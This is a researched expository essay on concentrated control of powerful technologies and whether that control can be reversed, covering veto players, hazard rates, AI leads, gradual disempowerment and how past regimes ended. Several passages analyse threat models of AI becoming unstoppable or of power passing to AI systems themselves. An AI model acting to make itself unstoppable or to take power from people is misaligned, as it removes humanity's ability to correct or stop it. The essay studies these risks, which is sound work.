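# Concentrated control of powerful technologies, and whether it can be reversed

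## What does it mean to control a technology, and when is control hard to reverse?

Some technologies, often called transformative technologies, are powerful enough to change who can coerce, feed or destroy whole societies. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, engineered pathogens may be another, and much recent writing on the subject is about artificial intelligence (AI). Whoever controls such a technology has power over the people who do not, and those people may find it hard to take that control away.

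Researchers disagree about how concentrated control affects humanity's chances of survival. A small group with secure control of a dangerous technology might make a fatal mistake that nobody else could correct, but it might also keep the technology from thousands of other people, any one of whom could have made a fatal mistake. Weighing these possibilities requires clear definitions, because people use "control", "irreversible" and "survival" to mean more than one thing.

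### Starting and stopping

Control of a technology is the practical ability to decide whether and how people use it. If a minister has full legal authority over a system that only four engineers know how to run, the engineers hold much of the control. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, similarly draws on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist.

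Control includes the ability to start something and the ability to stop it, and a person can have one without the other. Montesquieu drew this distinction for governments in *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). His "power of resolving" was the right to issue decrees on one's own authority or to amend someone else's, and his "power of rejecting" was the right to annul another's decision, as the tribunes could in Rome. He thought a king should be able to reject laws, because otherwise the legislature would soon strip him of his powers, but that liberty would be lost if the king could also make them.

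A veto is the power to stop an action without the power to start it. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a "veto player" as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some vetoes come from a constitution, and others arise from circumstance. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* gives the example of a small party that joins a coalition and can then block its partners. Technologies are subject to both kinds. A regulator may have a legal veto over a reactor, and the only manufacturer of a crucial part also has a veto, though no law grants it.

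Vetoes preserve the status quo, so they protect people only when the status quo is safe. Each additional person who can veto changes to a dangerous machine makes it a little less likely to be switched on, but also a little harder to switch off once it is running. Montesquieu made a related complaint about the Roman tribunes. He blamed "infinite mischiefs" on their power to halt the execution of laws as well as the making of them.

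Control of a technology is more concentrated when fewer people must agree before they can use it without anyone else being able to stop them. If a safe has two keyholders and the lock needs both keys, two people must agree to open it, but if either key works alone, one person is enough. A list of owners or committee members is therefore not enough to show how concentrated control is. It is also necessary to know the voting rule and whether the people on the list could really refuse. This measure applies to each safe separately, so it does not capture the difference in danger between a thousand safes with one keyholder each and a single safe that only one person in the world can open.

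The number of people needed to stop a technology should be counted separately from the number needed to start it. Starting up a nuclear power station takes a licence, inspections and a trained crew, but one operator can shut the reactor down. An outbreak of a pathogen can start with one careless technician, and stopping it may take the health services of a continent, if they can stop it at all.

A person who can stop a machine may still fail to do so in time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an example that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. The owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output could halt it at any time, but he goes bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's larger worry was that machines could act so fast and irrevocably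 that people would not have the information to step in before the action was complete.

### Effects that nobody can undo, and rulers whom nobody can remove

When people call a technology irreversible, they may mean that nobody can undo its effects or that nobody can remove the people in charge of it. Either problem can occur without the other.

Coal-fired power stations can have lasting effects without anyone having lasting control over them. Governments can tax, nationalise or close them, and their owners often change, but none of this removes the carbon dioxide already in the air. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of definitions, includes an extreme example in which climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. That loss would not depend on anyone staying in power, and removing every official responsible would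 not reverse it.

Control can last even when its effects are easy to reverse. Montesquieu imagined a legislature that never dissolves and only fills the seats of members who die. Such a body could repeal any of its own laws, but if it became corrupt, he wrote, the evil would be "past all remedy". People who live under a succession of legislatures, and think badly of the present one, can at least hope for the next. A modern equivalent might be a ruler with sole command of a country's payment system. He can reverse anything he does with it, such as freezing a critic's bank account, but his subjects cannot take the system away from him.

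Irreversible effects and irremovable controllers call for different precautions. If nobody can repair a technology's effects, the people who might refuse have to do so before it is in use, because voting out those responsible later does little to help. The precaution against controllers nobody can remove is to watch how they hold their position, even while each decision looks harmless. Having both problems at once is worse than having either alone.

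### Degrees of reversibility

Control can be more or less reversible, depending partly on how much effort and harm it would take to reverse it. Voters can replace some governments through an election. If only a civil war could remove a government, its control is still reversible, but only in a weak sense.

Reversal also takes time, and how quick it must be depends on the harm. Ten years is fast for dismantling an industry but far too slow for stopping a missile that arrives in half an hour. Critch and Krueger also allow for a technology that becomes unstoppable only after people have deployed it, in which case people might not notice when it becomes too late to stop it.

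Then there is the matter of who could do the reversing. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how AI might make institutions last for extremely long periods, describes institutions that are stable in the face of everything except certain people's decisions. A dictatorship that the dictator could dissolve tomorrow, and that nobody else ever could, is like that. It is reversible for one person and irreversible for eight billion. Where the worry is about concentrated control, then, the useful meaning of reversibility is whether the people who do *not* hold control could take it back or redistribute it, at what cost and how soon. (Lock-in, the essay's own term, is broader. It covers any event after which some important feature of the long-run future is much less open than before, and it can leave nobody in control at all. Extinction is one example.)

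Critch and Krueger define the most extreme case, a technology that is "unstoppable to humanity". Once it is deployed, no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse its transformative impact, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Redirecting the impact does not count as stopping it. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it is unstoppable and also changes the world at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. A prepotent technology would not necessarily be lethal, because people might still be able to steer its effects. But Critch and Krueger think survival would take great care, since human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food. They wrote the definition for AI, but the unstoppable part could also describe a self-spreading organism.

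Unanimity is a very demanding test. An ordinary tyranny does not meet it, because "everyone" includes the tyrant, and the tyranny would end quickly if he and his guards joined the agreement. So the definition covers effects that nobody can undo but leaves out control that only its holders could give up. Stead and Hobbs come closer to describing that kind of control. Their extreme case is a small group that uses AI to severely disempower most people, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

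Since control includes the ability to stop a technology, nobody controls one that can't be stopped. This includes the people who launched it, although they may still be able to steer what follows.

### Survival and existential catastrophe

Long-run survival means that humanity avoids extinction and permanent collapse for centuries or longer. Humanity could survive in this sense even if people were poor, frightened and unfree.

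An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can recover from, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. Existential catastrophe is distinct from extinction because humanity survives in the dystopia. For example, a permanent world tyranny that was very good at preventing wars and pandemics might improve humanity's odds of survival and still be an existential catastrophe. We couldn't describe this possibility if we used the two terms as synonyms.

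Greaves says a good definition of existential catastrophe should cover permanent totalitarian rule of the whole world. She notes that even philosophers who doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad are likely to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves observes that somebody writing shortly after such a takeover could not be certain it would be permanent. If there is some chance that the dictatorship will be brief, there is the same chance that no existential catastrophe has happened, judged by how things actually turn out. Claims that control is irreversible, like claims about survival, are therefore always claims about probabilities.

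### Why small yearly risks matter so much

The usual tool for such claims is the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Call it *r*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*), and if the rate never changes, the chance of getting through *T* years is

(1 − *r*)^*T*

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
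|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the yearly risk of failure to a tenth lets something last about ten times as long with the same odds of survival. Over one lifetime, people would hardly notice the difference between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 0.01%, since in most decades nothing would happen under either. Over 1,000 years, failure is probable at the higher risk, while survival is very probable at the lower one. The same arithmetic applies to a ruler's hold on power. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, and one with a 0.01% chance of falling each year has a 99% chance.

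The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction from causes unrelated to climate policy. The review concedes that this seems high, since people would have needed extraordinary luck to survive this long if they had always faced such a risk. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Critch and Krueger make a deliberately naive calculation for natural causes only. Since these have not wiped out humanity in the last 100 centuries, they put the chance of extinction in the next century at about 1% at most, or roughly 0.01% a year. They think human activity is by far the more likely cause if extinction comes soon.

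New technologies have no such record, so estimates of their risk rely on judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the survival formula in reverse to convert forecasts of the total risk over a whole period into yearly rates. These rates are the yearly chance of extinction through a genetically engineered pandemic, once people are able to cause one. The forecasts counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The yearly rate is 0.00016% for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, and 0.02286% for specialists in the field. If these rates held steady for 1,000 years, the chance of extinction would be about one in 600 at the superforecasters' rate and about one in five at the specialists' rate.

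Uncertainty about the rate also changes the calculation. If 0.1% and 0.01% a year seem equally likely, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Using the average rate, 0.055%, would wrongly give 0.4%.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that under any constant yearly risk to everyone at once, however small, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over time. Spare copies of a species or a hard drive help only against accidents that strike them separately. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, humanity would need the yearly risk to keep falling, fast enough that the total over all future years stays finite. One of Eubanks's formulas shows that a slow decline can be enough. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current value each year, the total risk over all future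 years equals that of 100 years at the starting rate, and the chance of lasting for ever is about 90%.

Whether people can change an arrangement affects how long a world is likely to last. If an arrangement carries a yearly risk of 0.1% and nobody can change it, the world's chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37%. If people see the fault and move after a century to an arrangement with a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chance rises to about 83%. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.01% and a change after a century raises it to 0.1%, the chance is only about 40%. The power to change an arrangement is worth having if people mostly use it to make things safer, and defenders of permanent control will say they don't.

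So we need to find out whether concentrating control in a few hands raises or lowers the yearly risk, and whether anyone can change the arrangement if it proves wrong.

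## Why does control of some technologies end up with a few people?

Some technologies are so expensive that only a few organisations can make them. Ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but very little about how hard the bomb was to make, which he thought was the most urgent thing to know about it. If a lone scientist could build one, he argued, small states would become the equals of great ones, and governments would lose much of their power over individuals. But only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort the bomb required, so he expected it to concentrate power further.

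George Orwell suggested a general rule, with exceptions, that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Workshops almost anywhere could produce muskets, and Orwell thought this was partly why the American and French revolutions succeeded. Rebels could not produce tanks or bombers. The rule describes who can resist whom, but it doesn't show whether wide access to a weapon is safe. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or might have plunged the world back into barbarism.

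Peaceful technologies can concentrate control in the same way. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000 and cut harvesting costs by about $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand, so only large growers harvested enough tomatoes to justify the price. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although those 600 produced far more tomatoes in total. About 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner stresses that nobody conspired to bring about these changes.

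The sums are much larger in AI. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says training a new version of one of the most advanced models now costs billions of dollars. Computing power on that scale is also scarce, and he says universities that produced many of the field's founding ideas have almost no access to the systems built on those ideas. Whoever supplies that computing power may also have a veto.

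Secrecy further reduces the number of people in control. Anyone who knows how to make a weapon might sell the design, so the people in charge have good reason to tell as few others as possible. Companies do the same with trade secrets. But outsiders who know nothing about a technology can't tell when insiders are making a mistake, and they may not know there is anything to object to.

### Do some technologies need a ruler?

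Some technologies also need faster decisions than a committee can make. Friedrich Engels used this argument against the anarchists in 1872. He said that even if the workers had their revolution and owned the cotton mills, the steam engine would still set the pace, so everyone would still have to turn up at fixed hours and do as the person coordinating the work told them. He thought the same was true of railways and ships at sea. Plato had already used the ship, with its one captain and obedient crew, as an argument for strong government.

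Winner points out that people who argue like this may be making either of two claims. The stronger is that a technology *requires* certain social arrangements, much as a car requires wheels. The weaker is that it is strongly *compatible* with them but could work without them. Supporters of solar power, for instance, often said that it suited a democratic society, without claiming that it required one. Winner also separates the arrangements inside a technical system from those in the society around it. Engels made a claim about life inside the mill and treated the effect on the rest of society as a separate matter.

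Some critics of nuclear power made the stronger claim about society as a whole. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that a country might be able to rely on it safely only if the country was totalitarian. Winner uses a legal study by Russell Ayres to explain how nuclear power could have this effect. Reactors produce plutonium, which a country can recycle as fuel, and the more plutonium there is, the greater the risk that terrorists or criminals will steal some. Governments would respond with background checks, wiretaps and informers. Ayres thought that if some plutonium did go missing, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to find it would be overwhelming.

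France has got most of its electricity from reactors since the 1980s and recycles plutonium, yet it is still a democracy, so the stronger claim is false about society as a whole. The claim is much more plausible inside the power station, which nobody could run safely without trained operators, security checks and a clear line of command. The weaker claim also holds up, since a state-owned company runs the reactors and few citizens have any say in how it does so. But this is partly because the weaker claim is so hard to refute, as almost any large system is compatible with hierarchy. Ayres's worst case also depended on a theft, and France's experience does not show what a government would do after one.

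Winner's example of a technology that requires authority is the atom bomb. He says it needs a rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable, whatever the politics of the country that owns it. This seems right, but it is a claim about keeping outsiders away from the bomb. The chain of command could still require two people, or ten, to agree before anyone used it. The need for speed limits that number, but that need is rarely constant. As Winner says, a ship may need a captain at sea but only a caretaker at the dock. An emergency is therefore a reason for concentrated control only while the emergency lasts.

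### Leads that feed on themselves

A small lead in a technology can grow if the lead makes it easier to get further ahead. A firm with the best product earns the most, so it can buy more equipment and hire better researchers, and its next product may be better still. Konwinski describes the same few companies accumulating the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers. Winner describes a similar process behind the tomato harvester. For decades, research at America's agricultural colleges had tended to favour large agricultural businesses, and the success of those businesses helped to sustain that bias.

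But a lead reinforces itself only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its rivals. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and its rival has 80. If both grow by 50% a year, the gap in numbers widens, but the leader always has 1.25 times as many researchers. If the leader's success lets it grow by 60% a year while the rival still grows by 50%, it will have 1.7 times as many after five years and 2.4 times as many after ten. If instead the rival grows by 60%, perhaps because it can copy what the leader had to discover, it overtakes the leader in the fourth year. AI could produce a self-reinforcing lead if the best systems did much of the work of designing better ones, and if rivals could not get systems nearly as good.

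Early leads can also last because people build around them. Winner says societies have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Once they have bought the equipment and formed the habits, changing course means giving some of that up.

### Replacing people who might refuse

The owner of a technology usually needs other people to operate it, and they can go on strike. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting the iron moulders' union, spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and he gave up on them after three years. By then they had let him replace the union's members with unskilled workers. Winner, who takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, uses it to show that efficiency is not the only reason people adopt new machines. An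 owner may be willing to lose money to get rid of workers who can refuse to work.

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964), an American historian of technology and cities, made this process central to his account of history. He believed that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics was small-scale production, mostly by human skill and animal energy, directed by the farmer or craftsman who did the work. Its achievements were modest, but it was widespread and needed little, so it recovered well from disasters. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of labourers, soldiers and officials into what Mumford called human machines. These could build and destroy on a scale that no village could, but they were fragile. A single missing link in the chain of command could make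 the whole machine fall apart, and its parts were human beings with purposes of their own, who sometimes disobeyed.

Mumford thought that by 1964 automation had ended authoritarian technics' dependence on people who could disobey. He believed the public accepted these technics because of what he called a "magnificent bribe". Modern technology offers everyone food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that even the rich could hardly get before. In return, people must want only what the system provides and accept all of it. He said he meant this as a warning about what might happen, not a prediction.

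Mumford's contrast groups together features that don't always occur together. A few enormous factories make the chips for mobile phones, but billions of people use the phones for their own purposes. Conversely, a person growing a dangerous virus in a garage would be working on a small scale, relying mostly on skill, and directing his own work. Mumford also thought that even the elite were trapped in the modern system and that nobody visible gave the orders. If so, the worry is less that a few people have control than that nobody does. Both worries appear in recent arguments about AI.

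### Why rulers have needed other people

The political version of the argument is much older than Mumford. In a 1742 essay in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume found it surprising that a few people govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He explained this by saying that government rests on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to persuade his own armed guards to follow him.

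Hume thought that a government rests on people's opinions that it is useful to them, that its rulers have a right to power, or that it protects a right to property. He considered fear less fundamental, because a tyrant has only one man's strength and can frighten the public only if enough people already obey him for some other reason.

Rulers need some people to cooperate with them, but the number may be very small. Hume's sultan needed the good opinion of his guards, but with it he could treat everyone else terribly. The need for cooperation has given some of the people near a ruler a veto, which they have occasionally used to bring the ruler down, but it has never guaranteed decent government.

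The political theorist Hannah Arendt noticed that technology might remove this limit. She wrote in *On Violence* that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change that, by letting one man with a push button destroy anyone he liked. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) quotes a prediction that robots would replace human soldiers "within a very few years". More than half a century later they have not, which is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates in this subject.

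Robots would still need people to build and repair them. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), accepts this but doubts that it helps much, because programmers and electricians can justify doing their jobs under a tyrant far more easily than soldiers can justify shooting dissenters. A technician's refusal to work also takes longer to have an effect than a soldier's refusal to fire, because the robots keep firing until something breaks. But a ruler with only a few hundred technicians may find them harder to replace than ordinary soldiers, so each could have more power than a soldier did.

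### What changes if machines do the work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from soldiers to nearly everything people do for a state or an economy. They think states and economies serve people fairly well mainly because they can't run without human work. People can influence these systems visibly by voting and boycotting, but they also have influence because their work is needed, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to underrate because nobody has ever lived without it.

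Kulveit and colleagues discuss three ways governments depend on their citizens. Citizens pay taxes, so a government that wants revenue has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. They also staff the army and the police, and may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolution. And they write, interpret and enforce the laws, using their own judgement. Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence with some of the pressure that turned South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies, after governments there had invested in educating their people.

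If machines did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from whoever owned the machines. This would be a very large change, since wages have made up around 60% of America's national income for over a century. The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be less answerable to the public, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. They are evidence only for the part of the argument about taxes, because they have still needed human soldiers and police, as has every state so far.

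Machines could also do the work of the security forces. An automated police force might watch far more people than a human one could, and might break up a protest while it was still small. A human soldier decides for himself which orders to refuse, perhaps after thinking about his family in the next town. Engineers can build a machine to refuse certain orders, but whoever writes its instructions decides which ones. A ruler who once needed many thousands of people to agree before using force might therefore need only the few who can give the machines instructions.

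Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen mainly through competition, without the need for a plot or a power-seeking machine. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper machines decide. A country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fear falling behind one that doesn't. Rulers have a further motive, as McCormick did, because machines they can control won't form factions or object on moral grounds. Companies that gain from automation can then spend some of their profits on persuading governments to permit more of it, which makes the process harder to stop at any one point.

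Kulveit and colleagues think the change could be pleasant for a long time. In a milder version of their scenario, people are richer than before and public services work well, but politicians get their advice and draft laws from AI systems, and elections matter less and less. This is close to Mumford's bribe. In the severe version, people can no longer afford land or energy because using them for machines is more profitable. They also stress that power might pass to the AI systems themselves, leaving no group of humans in control. This would differ from a dictatorship with robot guards, though most people would have lost their influence in both.

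Ball (2026) has since made the same argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on a blog by the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI, which builds AI systems itself. He quotes Hume and draws the same conclusion about soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He writes that a state may no longer need a bargain with the whole of society if it can project force with autonomous systems and collect its revenue from data centres. People could then start to lose their power even while they went on voting. Ball cites James Madison's warning in the *Federalist Papers* against trusting "parchment barriers", meaning written limits on power with nothing to enforce them.

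Ball does not want to spread the technology as widely as possible. He says the balance of power is wrong in a world where any malicious person can easily harm millions, and also in one where a single company or a few companies run the economy. The post gives his own views, not OpenAI's, but he works for OpenAI, which would be one of those few companies. He sets out principles but does not yet say how anyone would enforce them.

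Events may not go this far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which it considers highly unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. For example, workers who can still vote and strike could tax or forbid the machines that would replace them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This reply is stronger for a single firm or a small country than for a large country or an alliance, which can protect its own market but would still face military rivals.

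People can also hand over work to machines without handing over control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says delegation may reduce people's influence if they come to depend on the systems and lose any practical way to challenge or replace them. A city that automates its tax office gives up much less control if it keeps enough trained clerks to reopen the old one than if it dismisses them all. But such skills may be hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in them as soon as they think machines will take over, which could be well before the machines are good enough.

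### What spreads control

Other forces work against concentration. The first maker of a new technology shows everyone else that it is possible, so they don't have to risk years on something that might not work. Spying and theft can shorten the work further. Orwell expected the Russians to have the bomb within a few years, and they tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Rival firms also have strong reasons to catch up, as do rival states, which don't like to depend on another state's goodwill.

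Prices also tend to fall. Orwell noted that the breech-loading rifle was fairly complex, yet scores of countries could make it and smugglers could get it to almost anyone. He thought later weapons had favoured the state, and that only a way of fighting without huge industrial plants could reverse this. By 1969 Arendt was quoting strategists who thought biological weapons offered one. They described these weapons as cheap enough for countries that could not afford nuclear forces, and said even "small groups of individuals" might use them to upset the balance between great powers.

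How far a technology spreads depends on which part of making and using it is difficult or expensive. Knowing how an atom bomb works is not enough to make one, because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to produce. A pathogen might take experts years to create, but it then reproduces on its own. AI lies between the two. Training an advanced model costs a great deal, but the result is a file of numbers, known as weights, which anyone can copy. If a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Running a few copies is fairly cheap, although anyone who wants to run a million still needs a data centre.

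### Who controls AI now

The best AI models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports on the same data, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the typical model stays on top for about seven weeks.

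Leads in AI have so far got shorter, whereas we would expect them to get longer if being ahead made it much easier to get further ahead. But the index ranks models, so a lead can end when a firm replaces its own best model with a newer one, and the firm is still ahead. The lead can also pass many times between very few firms. In September 2026 a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third among developers. All three are American, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

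Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are close behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other practical tasks that have made Anthropic a lot of money. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

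The true gap may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the lag would be seven or eight months. The gap also varies by task. An October 2026 figure on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more than most to anyone worried about an attack.

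How much any of these lags matters depends on what the leader could do in the meantime. Four months matters little if the leader is selling a better writing assistant, but it could matter a lot if the leader can use its model to break into its rivals' computers, or to speed up its own research so much that they never catch up. Two groups with the same model may also have very different amounts of power if one can run it on a single rack of machines and the other across several data centres.

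Test scores also can't show who would be in charge in a crisis. Even when a ranking has three companies near the top, a government with authority over all three might be able to take control of their systems in an afternoon, and the apparent competition between them would then matter very little. Whether it could do so would depend on the law, who holds the passwords, who can cut off power to the data centres, and whether the engineers would cooperate. Similar facts within each company would determine whether one executive could use the best model in secret or would need the agreement of many colleagues.

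Open models are harder to seize because they aren't held in one place. A government that took over every leading developer would still leave copies of slightly older models on computers all over the world, which would limit what it could do with its lead. But nobody could remove those copies later, even if there were good reasons to stop everyone from running them.

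## How did past concentrations of power end?

People have gained and lost power over others for about 5,000 years, so history offers some evidence about what makes control reversible. Totalitarian regimes try to control every part of their subjects' lives. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, names three things that have cut such regimes short: competition from other countries, resistance at home, and the difficulty of passing power to a successor. Resistance matters most when soldiers and officials join it, because rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. Beyond Clare's three causes, an economy may fail so badly that a regime can no longer pay its supporters, or a higher authority may remove a subordinate who has grown too powerful, as a government can do to a general or a company.

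Several of these causes usually operate at once. Economic failure rarely removes anyone from power by itself, but it gives soldiers, rivals and reformers a reason to act.

### Nazi Germany

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and foreign armies forced his regime to surrender in May 1945. Opponents inside Germany came closest to overthrowing him on 20 July 1944, when Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a briefcase a few feet from him. The plotters meant to seize Berlin with the army's reserve troops, but Hitler survived. His power depended on the cooperation of his officers, and most of them went on obeying him once they knew he was alive.

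Defeating Nazi Germany took almost six years of war and the combined strength of the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Empire. About 40 million people died in Europe, including some six million Jews whom the regime and its helpers murdered. Hitler had quickly become harder to stop. In March 1936 he sent a small force into the Rhineland, where treaties forbade German troops, and France could probably have driven it out with far less bloodshed than the later fighting involved.

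### The Soviet Union

Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Just over three weeks later his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a closed session of the party congress. Nobody had restrained Stalin while he lived. Several of the men who made these changes after his death had signed his execution lists, and they acted partly because any of them could have been next.

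The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), notes how far killing inside the Soviet Union fell after Stalin's death. The succession changed how the Communist Party used its control, but the party kept its monopoly on power for almost four more decades.

By the late 1980s the Soviet economy was failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev tried to save the system by loosening it. He allowed contested elections in 1989, and the Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly in 1990. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined him to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition, and some tank crews sided with him.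 Accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order to attack. The coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

In 1991, a few units' refusal to follow orders ended nearly 74 years of Communist rule in the Soviet Union within three days. A similar refusal probably could not have done so in 1951. By 1991 the soldiers could side with an elected politician, because Gorbachev had permitted the elections.

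Only three civilians died resisting the coup in Moscow, but the wider collapse did much more harm. Wars broke out in the Caucasus and Tajikistan, and life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. Not everyone under communism became free. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, followed the 16 countries that communists ruled in 1988. Five soon ceased to exist, Afghanistan fell to warlords, five became democracies, and in the other five the old regime survived. Of the 22 new states formed in the break-up, nine became autocracies, although three of those later democratised.

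### China after Mao

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. Less than a month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, who had helped to drive the purges of the Cultural Revolution. Hua could do this because a leading army marshal and the commander of the leaders' bodyguard supported him. By December 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the dominant figure, and he began to move China towards a market economy.

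China changed course mainly through succession, which took a little over two years. By then, tens of millions had already died in the famine after 1958. The Communist Party stayed in power and has now ruled for 77 years, longer than its Soviet counterpart did.

A senior officer's refusal had much less effect in China than in Moscow. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party replaced him and put him on trial, and in June other troops, including men from his own army, opened fire and killed at least several hundred people. One officer's refusal doesn't stop an operation if his superiors can find someone else to carry it out. The Moscow plotters faced refusals from several units at once and had no time to replace them.

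Deng's generation also tried to stop another Mao from emerging. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, but the legislature removed the limit in 2018.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company received its royal charter in 1600. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, and early in the nineteenth century it had an army of more than 200,000 men, most of them Indian. This private firm governed more people than the British state did at home.

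Parliament took control away from the East India Company in stages. An act of 1773 began to regulate the Company's government of India, and another in 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading at all in 1833. The Company's friends and shareholders in Parliament fought some of these changes, but it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years, and it had needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy.

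Indian soldiers of the East India Company mutinied at Meerut in May 1857, and British forces took more than a year to suppress the rebellion that followed. In August 1858, 85 years after its first act regulating the Company, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. The mutiny prompted the transfer, but it was possible because a higher authority could remove the Company from power. Without one, the Company might have won the war and continued to rule.

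By common estimates, at least 100,000 Indians died. The British government then replaced the Company as ruler, which was not what the soldiers had rebelled for. It stayed until 1947, so Parliament was able to reverse the Company's control long before the people of India could end foreign rule.

### How long autocracies last

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens, so a larger dataset helps. Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its formal and informal rules about who can lead and whose interests count. By this definition, Iran had one autocratic regime under two shahs and has had another since the clerics took over in 1979.

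The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military regimes and for personal dictatorships, in which one man decides policy and appointments. Monarchies had about a 2% chance of falling in any year, compared with about 13% for military regimes.

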